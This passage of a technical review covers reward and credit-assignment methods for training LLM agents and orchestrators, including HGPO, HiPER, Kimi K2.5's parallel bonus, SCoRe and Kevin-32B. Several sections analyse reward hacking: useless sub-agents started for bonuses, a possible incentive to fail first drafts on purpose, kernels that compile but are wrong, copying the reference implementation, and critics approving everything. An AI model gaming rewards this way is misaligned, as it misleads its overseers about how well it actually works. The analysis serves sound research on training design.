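With *α* = 1, the default, closer matches count for more. The table shows the weights for *K* = 4 and how many steps had at least one match:

| Earlier states that must match | Weight | ALFWorld steps with a match | WebShop steps with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 97% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 77% | 59% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 54% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.27 | 34% | 21% |
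| 4 | 0.33 | 19% | 9% |

The comparison with the largest weight is therefore missing for most steps. HGPO leaves out any comparison that gives an advantage of zero, so it computes the advantage for those steps from the looser comparisons.

With the 1.5B model, HGPO scored higher than GiGPO in every test. With the 7B model the two were nearly level:

| Model and memory | ALFWorld, GiGPO → HGPO | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | WebShop |
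|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, *K* = 2 | 90.2 → 92.8 | 84.8 → 90.2 | 66.5 → 71.5 |
| 1.5B, *K* = 4 | 93.3 → 94.9 | 91.5 → 92.1 | 73.2 → 78.1 |
| 7B, *K* = 2 | 93.3 → 95.4 | 92.2 → 92.1 | 77.6 → 78.5 |
| 7B, *K* = 4 | 95.6 → 96.0 | 95.2 → 94.9 | 77.8 → 79.3 |

He and colleagues suggest that the larger model takes fewer unnecessary steps, so its histories differ less. *K* is also the number of past turns the agent can read. Raising it from 2 to 4 improved the small GiGPO agent by 3.1 points on ALFWorld and 6.7 on WebShop. These gains were larger than those from switching to HGPO at *K* = 2. It therefore seems worth checking that an agent can read enough past turns before changing how it gets credit.

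The two papers report different results for whole-run comparisons. Removing them from GiGPO substantially lowered performance on every task. HGPO doesn't use them, and adding them lowered its ALFWorld score from 92.8% to 88.2% at *K* = 2 and from 94.9% to 91.3% at *K* = 4. On WebShop, adding them helped at *K* = 2 and hurt at *K* = 4. Whether whole-run comparisons help therefore seems to depend on which other comparisons are used.

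### HiPER: choosing a subgoal and carrying it out

In a successful household run, the agent typically spends a few turns finding a cup, a few more cleaning it and the rest putting it away. HiPER makes the agent write down these subgoals. At each turn, the agent decides whether to keep or switch its subgoal, states the subgoal, and then gives a command. A single model does all of this, unlike in systems with an orchestrator and separate sub-agents.

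Peng and colleagues train a critic with two outputs. One predicts the reward when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal, and the other when it continues with a particular one. Suppose the agent has no subgoal yet and the critic predicts a 0.50 chance of success. It chooses "find a cup", which raises the prediction to 0.55, and then acts:

| Command | Prediction before | Prediction after | Credit for the command |
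|---|---|---|---|
| Look in a cupboard, which is empty | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Go to the worktop | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| Take the cup | 0.65 | 0.70 | +0.05 |

The subgoal gets credit for the whole stretch, 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20. Of this, 0.05 comes from choosing a better subgoal than usual and 0.15 from the three commands. A good subgoal can therefore still get a low score if the agent carries it out badly. (The full method also adds a shrinking share of later changes, within the stretch for commands and across later stretches for subgoals.)

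The decision to keep or switch has its own formula:

credit = (1 if the agent switched, otherwise 0, − probability of switching) × (value of a new subgoal − value of the old one)

Suppose a new subgoal is worth 0.7, the old one is worth 0.6, and the agent switches 20% of the time. Then switching gets 0.8 × 0.1 = +0.08, and keeping the old subgoal gets −0.2 × 0.1 = −0.02.

Peng and colleagues prove that these credits are unbiased if the critic is perfect and the method uses complete returns. Under similar assumptions, the credits for commands are no noisier than those from a critic that ignores subgoals. A real critic makes mistakes, and its size can matter. Replacing the 1.5B critic with a 0.5B one lowered ALFWorld success from 95.3% to 87.5% overall, and from 91.3% to 39.3% on tasks with two objects.

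With the full-size critic, HiPER reached 95.3% on ALFWorld and 71.4% on WebShop with the 1.5B model, and 97.4% and 83.3% with the 7B model. All four are higher than GiGPO's original scores. But the new prompt accounts for much of the gain on ALFWorld:

| Method, 1.5B model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
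| HiPER | – | 95.3% |

About half of HiPER's lead over GiGPO disappears when both use the same prompt. On the two-object tasks, GiGPO with that prompt scored slightly higher than HiPER, 92.9% against 91.3%.

HiPER also depends on a small penalty each time the agent keeps its subgoal, which discourages it from using one subgoal for the whole run. Without the penalty, success fell to 76.6%, below PPO with the same prompt. So two-level credit alone didn't produce a useful division into subgoals.

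*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite failure. By the end of training with HiPER's penalty turned off, a 0.6B model was replacing a subgoal after a single turn on more than half of all turns, which left it with hardly any upper level. The paper's method, STAC, subtracts 0.1 from the advantage when the agent switches subgoals after one turn or keeps a subgoal that has already lasted eight turns or more.

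STAC raised success rates from 83.3% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 61.4% to 69.3% on WebShop, measured at the best checkpoint of each training run. With a 1B Llama model, ALFWorld success rose from 28.6% to 52.1%. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues did not test whether retuning HiPER's own penalty, or a simple ban on switching after one turn, would do as well.

### Closer matches leave fewer comparisons

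GRPO compares runs of the same task, GiGPO compares actions taken from the same state, and HGPO also takes into account the history leading to that state. Each extra condition makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer steps to compare. When He and colleagues trained only on steps whose state and history both matched, training failed.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a step succeeds half the time, so its reward has a variance of 0.25. A baseline averaged over seven other steps has a variance of 0.25 / 7 = 0.036, while a baseline from a single closely matched step has a variance of 0.25. The single match gives a smaller average squared error only if the seven-step baseline is biased by more than √(0.25 − 0.036) = 0.46. The difference in histories would therefore have to change the chance of success by more than 46 percentage points. With three close matches, the threshold is 22 points.

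A baseline from other runs with the wrong history gives a misleading advantage for one step, but it doesn't bias the average update, because it doesn't depend on the action the agent took there. The same is true of the baselines of Ben-Gal and Tong. The mismatch mainly adds noise. Bias can enter when the method divides by the standard deviation, or when one run visits a state twice and the first action affects the reward after the second.

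HGPO's weights reflect this balance. With a memory of two turns, equal weights scored 94.3% on ALFWorld and the default weights scored 92.8%. With four turns, the default scored 94.9% and equal weights scored 92.1%, but putting even more weight on close matches lowered the score to 93.6%. He et al. derive a formula for the noise in the weighted sum that assumes the comparisons are independent. Because the same steps appear in several comparisons, the true reduction in noise is probably smaller than the formula gives.

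Another solution is to create the matches deliberately. StraTA, the method of Xue and colleagues, generates four strategies for each task and runs each one eight times. It compares the strategies, then compares the runs that followed the same strategy. With the 1.5B model, it reached 90.7% on ALFWorld and 82.5% on WebShop, compared with 75.5% and 62.2% for GRPO with the same 32 runs per task. Part of the gain comes from choosing strategies that differ and having the agent flag its own unhelpful actions. In a smaller experiment, these two additions raised ALFWorld success from 79.0% to 88.6%.

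StraTA scores a strategy by the average of its best four runs out of eight. This keeps a few badly executed runs from lowering a good strategy's score. But a strategy that succeeds four times out of eight gets the same score as one that always succeeds, so the agent can't learn from the comparison to prefer the more reliable one.

HiPER's critic does not need exact matches because it can apply what it learned in one kitchen to another. Its errors come from wrong predictions rather than from small samples.

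### Runs of hundreds of turns

Two-level training works when a task has few subgoals and each subgoal takes few turns. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues counted an average of 5.6 subgoals in solved ALFWorld runs, and STAC's subgoals lasted about four turns each. At four turns per subgoal, a 500-turn task would have 125 subgoals, and assigning credit among them would be harder than assigning it among all the turns of an ALFWorld run.

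Under HiPER's settings, each subgoal's credit includes later changes in the critic's prediction, and the weight of those changes is multiplied by 0.95 with each subgoal. With six subgoals, the last change keeps 77% of its weight in the first subgoal's credit. With 125, it would keep only 0.2%, so the first subgoal's credit would depend almost entirely on what the critic predicted along the way.

Longer subgoals would help only up to a point. Splitting 500 turns evenly between two levels gives about 22 subgoals of 22 turns, while with three levels, each has only about eight parts. A three-level programming agent might have a plan for the whole project, a subgoal for each file and a command for each turn.

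Matching states would also become harder, because two programmers rarely have identical files after 200 edits, while two shoppers often see the same page. If no state repeats, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states instead of identical ones, which would bring back the mismatch that HGPO tries to remove. HGPO also has trouble with agents that summarize their history, because two summaries of the same events may use different words.

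This argument rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. The ALFWorld tests of GiGPO, HGPO, HiPER and STAC all stopped at 50 turns, and none compared two levels with three. Adding a third level to StraTA, with four intermediate plans under each strategy and eight runs for each plan, would raise the number of runs per task from 32 to 128. In HiPER, another level of subgoals would add another decision about when to switch, and the existing switching decision already needs a penalty to work well.

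## Rewarding the agent that directs the others

In HiPER, one agent chooses a subgoal and then carries it out. An orchestrator instead hands the subgoal to another agent, so much of its work is deciding who does what. These decisions are hard to score because a run shows only what happened under the option the orchestrator chose.

### What an orchestrator decides

Zhang's survey of orchestration lists five decisions: when to start a sub-agent, which agent gets the job, what the agents tell one another, how to combine their results, and when to stop. In the teams that *SwarmBench* (2026) defines, the orchestrator also chooses each new sub-agent's role, language model, tools and context. Shapley values fit such teams badly because no list of members exists before the run.

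Suppose an orchestrator adds the checker to the planner and solver of the running example, and the run succeeds. The team succeeds 80% of the time with the checker and 60% without it. If the checker never spoils a correct solution, 60 of every 80 successful runs would have succeeded without it. All 80 get a score of 1, so the score doesn't show which 20 needed the checker. The record of a run may help if it shows the checker correcting a mistake. The record helps less when the orchestrator calls a search agent, because the orchestrator might have answered correctly from memory.

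A decision not to start a sub-agent leaves even less to score, because there is no report to judge, no subtask to mark as finished and no agent to remove. To find out what a sub-agent would have added, the training program has to go back to that point, have the orchestrator write instructions for one, and run it. If one choice succeeds 60% of the time and the other 80%, the program needs about 40 runs of each for the difference to be twice its standard error.

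GRPO can learn about this decision without going back, as long as some runs in a sampling group use a sub-agent and others don't. But if an orchestrator starts a sub-agent in only 1% of its runs, 92% of sampling groups of eight won't include a run with one. If its first instructions to sub-agents are also clumsy, the few runs that use them will score below the rest, and training will make those runs even rarer.

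It might help to make the choice explicit, as HiPER does with subgoals. An orchestrator could write "start" or "don't start" at every turn, so that the decision not to start a sub-agent would have its own tokens, which training could make more or less likely.

Stopping is easier to test. After each round of work, the program can ask for an immediate answer and score it, which takes one message instead of a whole run. Suppose the answer is right 50% of the time after one round, 65% after two and 68% after three, and another round is justified only if it adds more than 5 percentage points. The orchestrator should then stop after the second round, because the third adds only 3 points.

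As of May 2026, Zhang had found no method that explicitly trained the stopping decision. *E³-Orch* (August 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator that makes this decision. In each round, the orchestrator sets a milestone, splits it into subtasks and assigns them to agents according to their abilities, costs and tools. It then combines the results and either begins another round or answers.

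### Kimi K2.5: bonuses for parallel work

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by Moonshot AI, describes how the company trained an orchestrator to run many sub-agents at once. The orchestrator has one tool for creating a sub-agent with its own instructions and another for giving it a task. Each sub-agent works separately and returns a single message.

Moonshot trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on fixed, earlier versions of the model. Like search results, their reports are text that the orchestrator reads but that training doesn't make more or less likely. To save computing power, Moonshot starts with small models as sub-agents and moves to larger ones later.

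Moonshot froze the sub-agents to avoid dividing credit among them and to keep training stable. But the orchestrator's own decisions still share credit equally, because every token it writes in a run gets the same advantage, as in GRPO. If a successful run started 30 sub-agents and only ten were useful, training reinforces the decisions to start all 30.

The reward has three parts:

reward = *λ*₁ × parallel bonus + *λ*₂ × finish rate + task result

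The parallel bonus rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents. The bonus is meant to prevent *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself. Zhang's survey calls it a reward for speedup. The finish rate measures how many of the assigned subtasks the sub-agents complete. Without the finish-rate term, the orchestrator could collect the parallel bonus by starting many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly. Moonshot calls this form of reward hacking *spurious parallelism*. Both weights, *λ*₁ and *λ*₂, fall to zero during training, which leaves the task result as the only reward.

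Unlike GRPO, Moonshot's update doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the influence of the bonuses shrinks along with their weights.

Moonshot also built training tasks that are hard for one agent to finish within its step limit, such as searching many independent sources, reading long documents or downloading many files. The orchestrator's prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel.

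### When useless sub-agents pay

In an invented example, an orchestrator succeeds 60% of the time when it works alone. Starting several useless sub-agents distracts it and lowers its success rate to 55%, but earns it 0.30 in bonuses at the initial weights.

| Weights, as a share of their initial values | Reward when working alone | Reward with useless sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
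| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 17% (one sixth) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Using the useless sub-agents earns more reward than working alone until the weights have fallen to a sixth of their initial values, which takes 500 updates if they fall steadily to zero over 600. After that, working alone earns more, but never by more than 0.05. Detecting a difference that small takes about 780 runs of each kind, and by then the orchestrator may hardly ever work alone. It therefore still has to unlearn the habit of using sub-agents after the bonus is withdrawn.

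The finish rate gives only limited protection, because trivial subtasks are the easiest to finish. An orchestrator could earn both bonuses by asking ten sub-agents to look up today's date.

Still, there is a good argument for a temporary bonus. Suppose the orchestrator's first attempts to divide a task sensibly also lower the success rate to 55%, but with practice they would raise it to 75%. Without a bonus, training would discourage these attempts before they could improve. With the bonus, sensible and useless division both earn 0.85 at first, so the reward favors neither. Once sensible division has improved and the bonus is removed, it earns 0.75, while useless division earns 0.55.

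The schedule therefore has to keep the bonus long enough for the agent to learn good habits, then leave enough training without it for the agent to lose bad ones. Moonshot reports that accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training, which is consistent with the sub-agents being useful. But it did not publish a comparison with training without the bonuses, so it's unclear how much the bonuses helped.

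### Counting only the slowest sub-agent

A limit on the total number of steps would discourage parallel work. Ten sub-agents that take 20 steps each use 200 steps, even if they all finish in the time of 20. Moonshot therefore limits *critical steps*, which approximate how long the user has to wait:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent in that stage)

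Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which need 20, 25 and 40 steps, and one more step to write the answer. The total is 87 steps, but only 1 + 40 + 1 = 42 are critical. Dividing the same work more evenly, into 28, 28 and 29 steps, would reduce the critical steps to 31.

A fourth sub-agent that did 30 steps of useless work alongside the original three would leave the count at 42. So counting critical steps doesn't reward useless sub-agents, and it penalizes them only if one of them is the slowest. The measure includes waiting time but not cost. According to *Agent Swarm*, Moonshot AI's help page for the feature, swarm tasks use significantly more of a customer's credits than ordinary agent tasks.

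### Results and later versions

The swarm scored higher than a single K2.5 agent on all three benchmarks that Moonshot reports, in percent:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research in many steps) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (broad information gathering) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The BrowseComp gain depends heavily on which single-agent setup the swarm is compared with. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the single agent failed any task that exceeded this limit. When it could discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9%, which cuts the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. Sub-agents also help with the limit, because each has its own context and reports only its main findings. This advantage comes from using a team and doesn't depend on how the orchestrator was rewarded.

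The swarm could also do more work. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator had at most 15 steps, but each sub-agent had up to 100. To measure what training added, Moonshot would have had to test an untrained orchestrator with the same tools and limits.

On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, and the time savings were largest at the highest level. According to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, the swarm can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls for one task. Moonshot's training software can manage up to 100,000 agent tasks at once.

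Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, raised the limits to 300 sub-agents and about 4,000 steps. The newer Kimi K3 now runs the swarm. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch post, leaves training details to a technical report. The help page, which already mentions K3, still describes frozen sub-agents and a trained orchestrator, with a reward based on the result, parallel work and finished subtasks.

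The help page also reports very different BrowseComp scores, 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for the swarm. It doesn't name the model or settings used, so we can't tell from these scores whether the swarm improved between versions. On BrowseComp, the swarm reduced critical steps by about 40%, a smaller reduction than on WideSearch. One likely reason is that questions are harder to divide when their steps build on one another.

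### M-GRPO: training the sub-agents as well

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, train the main agent and the sub-agent together with a method called M-GRPO. The main agent plans, can use a reasoning tool and writes the answer. The sub-agent searches the web whenever the main agent calls it. Both start from Qwen3-30B-A3B but have separate parameters. An output in an invalid format earns zero. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted sum with these hand-set weights:

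| Agent | Valid format | Correct final answer | Language model's score for the subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 0.1 | 0.9 | – |
| Sub-agent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If the language model's scores run from 0 to 1, an excellent search in a failed run earns 0.6, while a useless search in a successful run earns 0.5. The sub-agent can therefore get credit for good work that the main agent wastes. Hong and colleagues call the balance between 0.4 and 0.5 crucial, but report no results with other weights.

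The main agent's reward has no term for delegation, so the agent has to learn from the final answer alone whether to call the sub-agent and what to ask it.

The program also compares rewards separately for each agent, much as in Dr. MAS. The team runs eight times on each question. The program compares the main agent's reward in each run with its average over all eight, and each sub-agent call's reward with the average for all sub-agent calls in those runs. As in SHARP, a call can score below average just because its subtask was harder.

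The number of calls varies from run to run, but the training software works best with batches of a fixed size. M-GRPO therefore uses exactly eight calls from every run, a number meant to cover about 99% of runs. The program randomly duplicates calls if a run has fewer than eight and randomly drops some if it has more.

Duplication changes how much each call counts. Suppose one run makes a single call with a reward of 0.9, and another makes eight calls with a reward of 0.3 each. The average over the nine calls is 0.37. After duplication, the single call counts eight times and the average is 0.60. This keeps runs with many calls from dominating the training, but it also gives one lucky call in a run with few calls a much stronger effect. A run with no calls has nothing to duplicate, and Hong and colleagues don't explain what happens then.

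They first trained the agents on simple questions to teach them the answer format, then on harder ones that the untrained team usually got wrong. In the second stage, the team with both agents trained earned the highest rewards, followed by the team with only the main agent trained, and then by a single agent with the sub-agent's tools. Training both agents also gave better results than training only the main agent on the GAIA, XBench-DeepSearch and WebWalkerQA benchmarks.

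Hong and colleagues present these results as curves, without a table of scores. Each benchmark result averages three tests of the same trained model, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Training the team of agents also used 64 GPUs, compared with 32 for the single agent. In a separate test, fixing the number of calls improved training, but some of the improvement may have come from fresher data, because the older version also learned from outdated runs.

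Two published examples illustrate what the main agent may learn from the final answer. Before training, the main agent called the sub-agent twice to solve a logic puzzle about a Rubik's cube and got it wrong. After training, it called the reasoning tool twice and the sub-agent only once, and got it right. The other question was where a species of aquarium fish had turned up in the wild. After training, the main agent told the sub-agent that pet owners had released the fish, a detail it had previously left out, and the team found the right place.

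M-GRPO trains its sub-agents along with the main agent, while Kimi K2.5 freezes them. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that freezing them loses some performance, at least with one kind of sub-agent and a few calls per run. Moonshot was concerned that training everything together would be unstable, and this could well matter more with a hundred sub-agents than with eight calls.

### Other signals for the orchestrator

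*Cognitive Kernel-Pro* (2025) gives the main agent a more detailed signal than M-GRPO does. It stores each of the main agent's steps together with the sub-agent's work that followed from it. It normalizes the feedback on the subgoal and on the whole task separately, then combines them into an advantage for that step, so two calls in the same run can get different credit. But success at a subgoal doesn't show that the subgoal was worth setting, since a sub-agent can correctly look up a fact that is irrelevant to the task.

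Zhang's survey also covers two other systems with trained orchestration, WideSeek-R1 and Puppeteer, and classes both as directly studying rewards and orchestration. WideSeek-R1, which expands a search by adding more agents, also deals directly with credit assignment, while Puppeteer provides only indirect evidence about it. This suggests WideSeek-R1 does more to separate the orchestrator's contribution from the team's result, but the classification doesn't show whether either system can recognize an unnecessary sub-agent.

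Rewards designed for orchestration are still uncommon. Zhang found them in 7 of the 84 works. These rewards can measure the time saved by parallel work, whether the orchestrator split the task correctly, or how well it combined the results.

### What other laboratories have disclosed

Zhang also reviewed what companies had published about their own multi-agent systems by May 2026, and found that Moonshot's was the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI describes its Codex app as a command centre for programming agents that work in parallel. Anthropic's Claude Code comes with sub-agents and lets users define their own. Anthropic has also described how 16 copies of Claude built a C compiler together. In June 2025, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown discussed multi-agent AI in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*.

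According to Zhang, the public material on Codex and Claude Code did not disclose whether either company used reinforcement learning to train agents to work together. This can't be inferred from the products themselves, since a model might delegate well because training rewarded delegation, or because it is generally capable and follows good instructions.

Moonshot's account also leaves out the initial weights of the two bonuses, how quickly those weights fell, and exactly how the parallel bonus counts sub-agents. Without these details, outsiders can't work out how long creating useless sub-agents would have increased the reward.

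## Rewarding revision and self-assessment

Revision helps only if the new draft fixes more mistakes than it introduces, whether an orchestrator requests another round of work or an agent rewrites its own answer. MALT's refiner learns to revise well from many scored final versions of the same answer. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a simpler method, in which a model writes two drafts and is rewarded for the second. The model learned to write a better first draft and not revise it.

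### Why rewarding the final draft isn't enough

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) has a model answer a maths problem, then prompts it for a second draft by saying that the solution might contain an error, without indicating whether the answer was right. Before it was trained to self-correct, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of problems with its first draft and only 41.4% with its second. The second draft corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

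When only the second draft was rewarded, both drafts improved during training, but the second didn't improve more than the first. Kumar and colleagues point out that answering well at once and changing nothing earns the same reward on the training problems as revising well. Their figures also suggest a more direct reason. At the start, more than three quarters of the changes that affected correctness turned a right answer into a wrong one, so training would discourage changes before the model had learned to make good ones.

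Training the model to imitate corrections didn't solve the problem either. After fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones, its second drafts scored 1.8 percentage points higher than its first. When the researchers added pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model to leave right answers alone, the model didn't correct or spoil any answers on the test.

### SCoRe's two stages

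Their method, SCoRe, first trains the model to revise and only then to do both jobs. Stage I rewards the second draft and heavily penalizes any drift of the first draft from what the original model would write. The model can't raise its reward much by answering better at once, so it has to learn to revise. Stage II rewards both drafts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = *α* × (correctness of the second draft − correctness of the first)

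Correctness is 1 or 0, and Kumar and colleagues recommend an *α* above 1. These are the results on 500 maths problems, in percent:

| Training | First draft | Second draft | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 |
| Single answers only | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |
| SCoRe without Stage I | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |

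The abstract reports a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, because the change in accuracy from the first draft to the second went from −11.2 points to +4.4. Most of the improvement comes from spoiling fewer correct answers. The share of answers spoiled in revision fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share corrected rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. SCoRe's second draft is also just 2.6 points better than the first draft of a model trained on single answers, which writes half as much text.

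The model did learn to repair code. SCoRe trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming tasks and tested it on another, HumanEval, where the share of programs it corrected rose from 7.9% to 15.2%.

### When a poor first draft pays

The bonus could teach a model to fail on purpose. Adding up both drafts' rewards and the bonus gives

total = (1 − *α*) × first draft + (1 + *α*) × second draft

With *α* = 2, the totals are:

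| First draft | Second draft | Total without the bonus | Total with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |

A model that already knows the answer earns 3 by getting it wrong first and 2 by getting it right twice. Spoiling the first draft may make the second worse, so suppose that honest first drafts are right with probability *p* and that spoiling them lowers final accuracy by *d*. Spoiling then pays if

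*d* < *p* × (*α* − 1) / (*α* + 1)

With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 2, the limit is 0.2, so deliberately failing the first draft increases the expected reward if it lowers final accuracy by less than 20 points. With *α* at 1 or below, it increases the expected reward only if it improves the second draft. The bonus resembles potential-based shaping, but the final potential isn't fixed at zero, so the usual guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged doesn't apply.

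The model has an incentive to fail on the first draft only if the update credits that draft with the total reward. Kumar and colleagues add the bonus to the second draft's reward, so if the update credits each draft only with its own reward, failing on the first brings no gain. But then the bonus no longer rewards progress. The second draft can't change how good the first one was, so the bonus in effect just multiplies the second draft's reward by 1 + *α*.

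Kumar and colleagues' written objective does add up both rewards. With this objective, SCoRe discourages deliberately wrong first drafts by penalizing drift from a reference model, which seldom produces them, and by starting from the Stage I model, whose first drafts stay close to the original model's. This seems to have been enough, since first drafts were right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus.

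### Scoring a chain of drafts

SCoRe used only two drafts, with no feedback between them. In later work, the model writes more drafts and receives test results after each one. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a model, Kevin-32B, to write CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. A kernel must be correct and should also be fast, so engineers normally write many versions. An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to PyTorch, a standard software library.

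Suppose a run has four drafts, and the first through fourth drafts in other runs of the same task have average scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table compares three ways to credit this run's drafts. The third and fifth columns show values before a baseline is subtracted.

| Draft | Score | Last draft only | Score minus average at that position | Later scores credited back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
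| 1. Doesn't compile | 0 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.42 |
| 2. Correct but slow | 0.8 | 1.5 | +0.3 | 1.04 |
| 3. New approach with a bug | 0 | 1.5 | −0.7 | 0.60 |
| 4. Bug fixed, fast | 1.5 | 1.5 | +0.6 | 1.50 |

If only the last draft is scored, all four get the same reward. According to Baronio and colleagues, an earlier system called RLEF does this with a single pass/fail reward. Comparing each draft with others at the same position gives each its own reward and accounts for later drafts having had more feedback. But it penalizes the third draft, even though the fast kernel wouldn't exist without it, and so discourages experiments.

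Kevin-32B's training rewards each draft for its own score plus 0.4 times the next draft's score, 0.16 times the one after that, and so on. Nothing is subtracted for a good early draft, so the model doesn't benefit from failing on purpose, as it can with SCoRe's bonus. The credit shrinks quickly, though, and the first draft gets only 6.4% of the fourth draft's score.

Baronio and colleagues also tried a slower discount of 0.8, and using the best later score instead of the sum. The sum with a discount of 0.4 worked best over eight drafts, even though its first drafts were worse. The best later score with a discount of 0.8 did better with fewer drafts.

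The program then compares all 64 drafts of a task, four from each of 16 runs, in one sampling group. As in MAPPA, this favours early work. If every draft scored 1, the first draft in a run would get a credit of 1.62 and the last would get 1. Comparing credits only among drafts at the same position, as MAGRPO does with turns, would remove this advantage.

The test used 100 new tasks and let every model generate 128 kernels per task. The numbers are the speed of the best kernel relative to PyTorch, averaged over tasks, with 0 for a task without a correct kernel.

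| Model | 128 runs of 1 draft | 32 runs of 4 drafts | 16 runs of 8 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, before training | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Trained on single drafts | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Kevin-32B | 0.65 | 1.02 | 1.10 |

Kevin-32B did slightly worse than the other trained model with one draft and much better with eight, which is good evidence that it learned to revise. The two models solved the same share of tasks, finding a correct kernel for 82% and beating PyTorch on 43%. Kevin-32B's training used four times as many kernels per task in each step, so part of its lead may come from more data.

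When Baronio and colleagues rewarded kernels for compiling alone, the model produced kernels that compiled but were incorrect. A smaller model copied the PyTorch reference and submitted it as a kernel. After long training, Kevin-32B's last drafts became repetitive nonsense, and the problem then spread to earlier drafts. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) continues work on the same task.

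### Rewards from discussion alone

Kernels come with a test, but much of what agents write does not. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, removed the external check and let agents reward one another. For each message, the program picks an agent at random. One writes a solution, one looks for mistakes in it, and one reads both and gives a score. A 3 means the solution is right and the criticism is wrong or unhelpful, a 2 means minor flaws, and a 1 means a fatal mistake. The rewards are

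solution = (score − 1) / 2, and criticism = 1 − solution

Whatever the solver gains, the critic loses. The scorer gets nothing for being right and −1 if its score is unreadable.

Four copies of Qwen2.5-3B were trained this way on 2,000 maths, coding and science problems. A trained agent working alone then scored 0.7 to 2.2 points higher than before on each of seven benchmarks. The largest gain overall was 19.8 points, on school maths problems using a conversation format called AutoGen. But AutoGen had lowered the untrained model's score from 84.0% to 52.6%, and training raised it only to 72.4%.

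Training one agent to play all three parts raised that score slightly more, to 73.4%. Four agents did better than one on average across all the benchmarks, but training them generated 16 times as much text.

### When judge and judged change together

The scorer in CoMAS is one of the models being trained, so its scoring standard can change as the solutions do. Xue and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the design. In a version without the scorer, several critics judged each solution directly. A solution's reward was the share of critics that approved it, and critics were rewarded for agreeing. The average reward rose from about 0.8 towards 1.0 as the agents learned to approve everything.

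In one published run, a solution gave the voltage across a copper strip as 0.95 volts, when the correct answer is about 16 millionths of a volt. Both critics accepted the solution, one of them after reporting a calculation error.

Without the critic, the scores drifted the other way, and the agents became stricter and stricter. Both versions ended up below the untrained model on average.

The full design kept its average reward near 0.5, which Xue and colleagues take as a sign of stability. But each solution and its criticism always share exactly 1 point, so their average is 0.5 even if the scores are random. A comparison with an answer key says more:

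| Training step | Solutions that are right | Approved solutions that are right | Right solutions that get approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.4% | 39.5% | 20.3% |
| 10 | 42.1% | 46.3% | 38.1% |
| 30 | 45.8% | 50.1% | 29.0% |

Approval became more reliable, but if the columns cover the same problems, an approved solution at the end was only about 4 percentage points more likely to be right than another picked at random. The last column peaked at step 10 and then fell, although Xue and colleagues describe it as rising with accuracy. Their example of a normal run shows how noisy the scores are. The problem is to find the length of a copper wire, and the correct answer is about 5,000 cm. A solution with that answer scored 2, and a later one with 4,840 cm scored 3.

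Longer messages may also get higher rewards. CoMAS prompts the critic to list every possible error, and a single convincing one is enough to win. If each invented complaint independently has a 10% chance of convincing the scorer, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41% with five complaints and 65% with ten. Responses grew steadily longer during training. Xue and colleagues interpret this as growing ability, which it may be, but they didn't compare messages of equal length. Penalizing length is a risky fix, because performance got worse when Baronio and colleagues tried it on kernels.

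A fixed judge from outside the team would at least keep the standard from changing, though agents can still learn to exploit its mistakes. Where a result can be checked, it is better for the check to determine whether a run gets a reward or a penalty, and for the agents' opinions to affect only the amount.

### SEPO: ratings around a checked result

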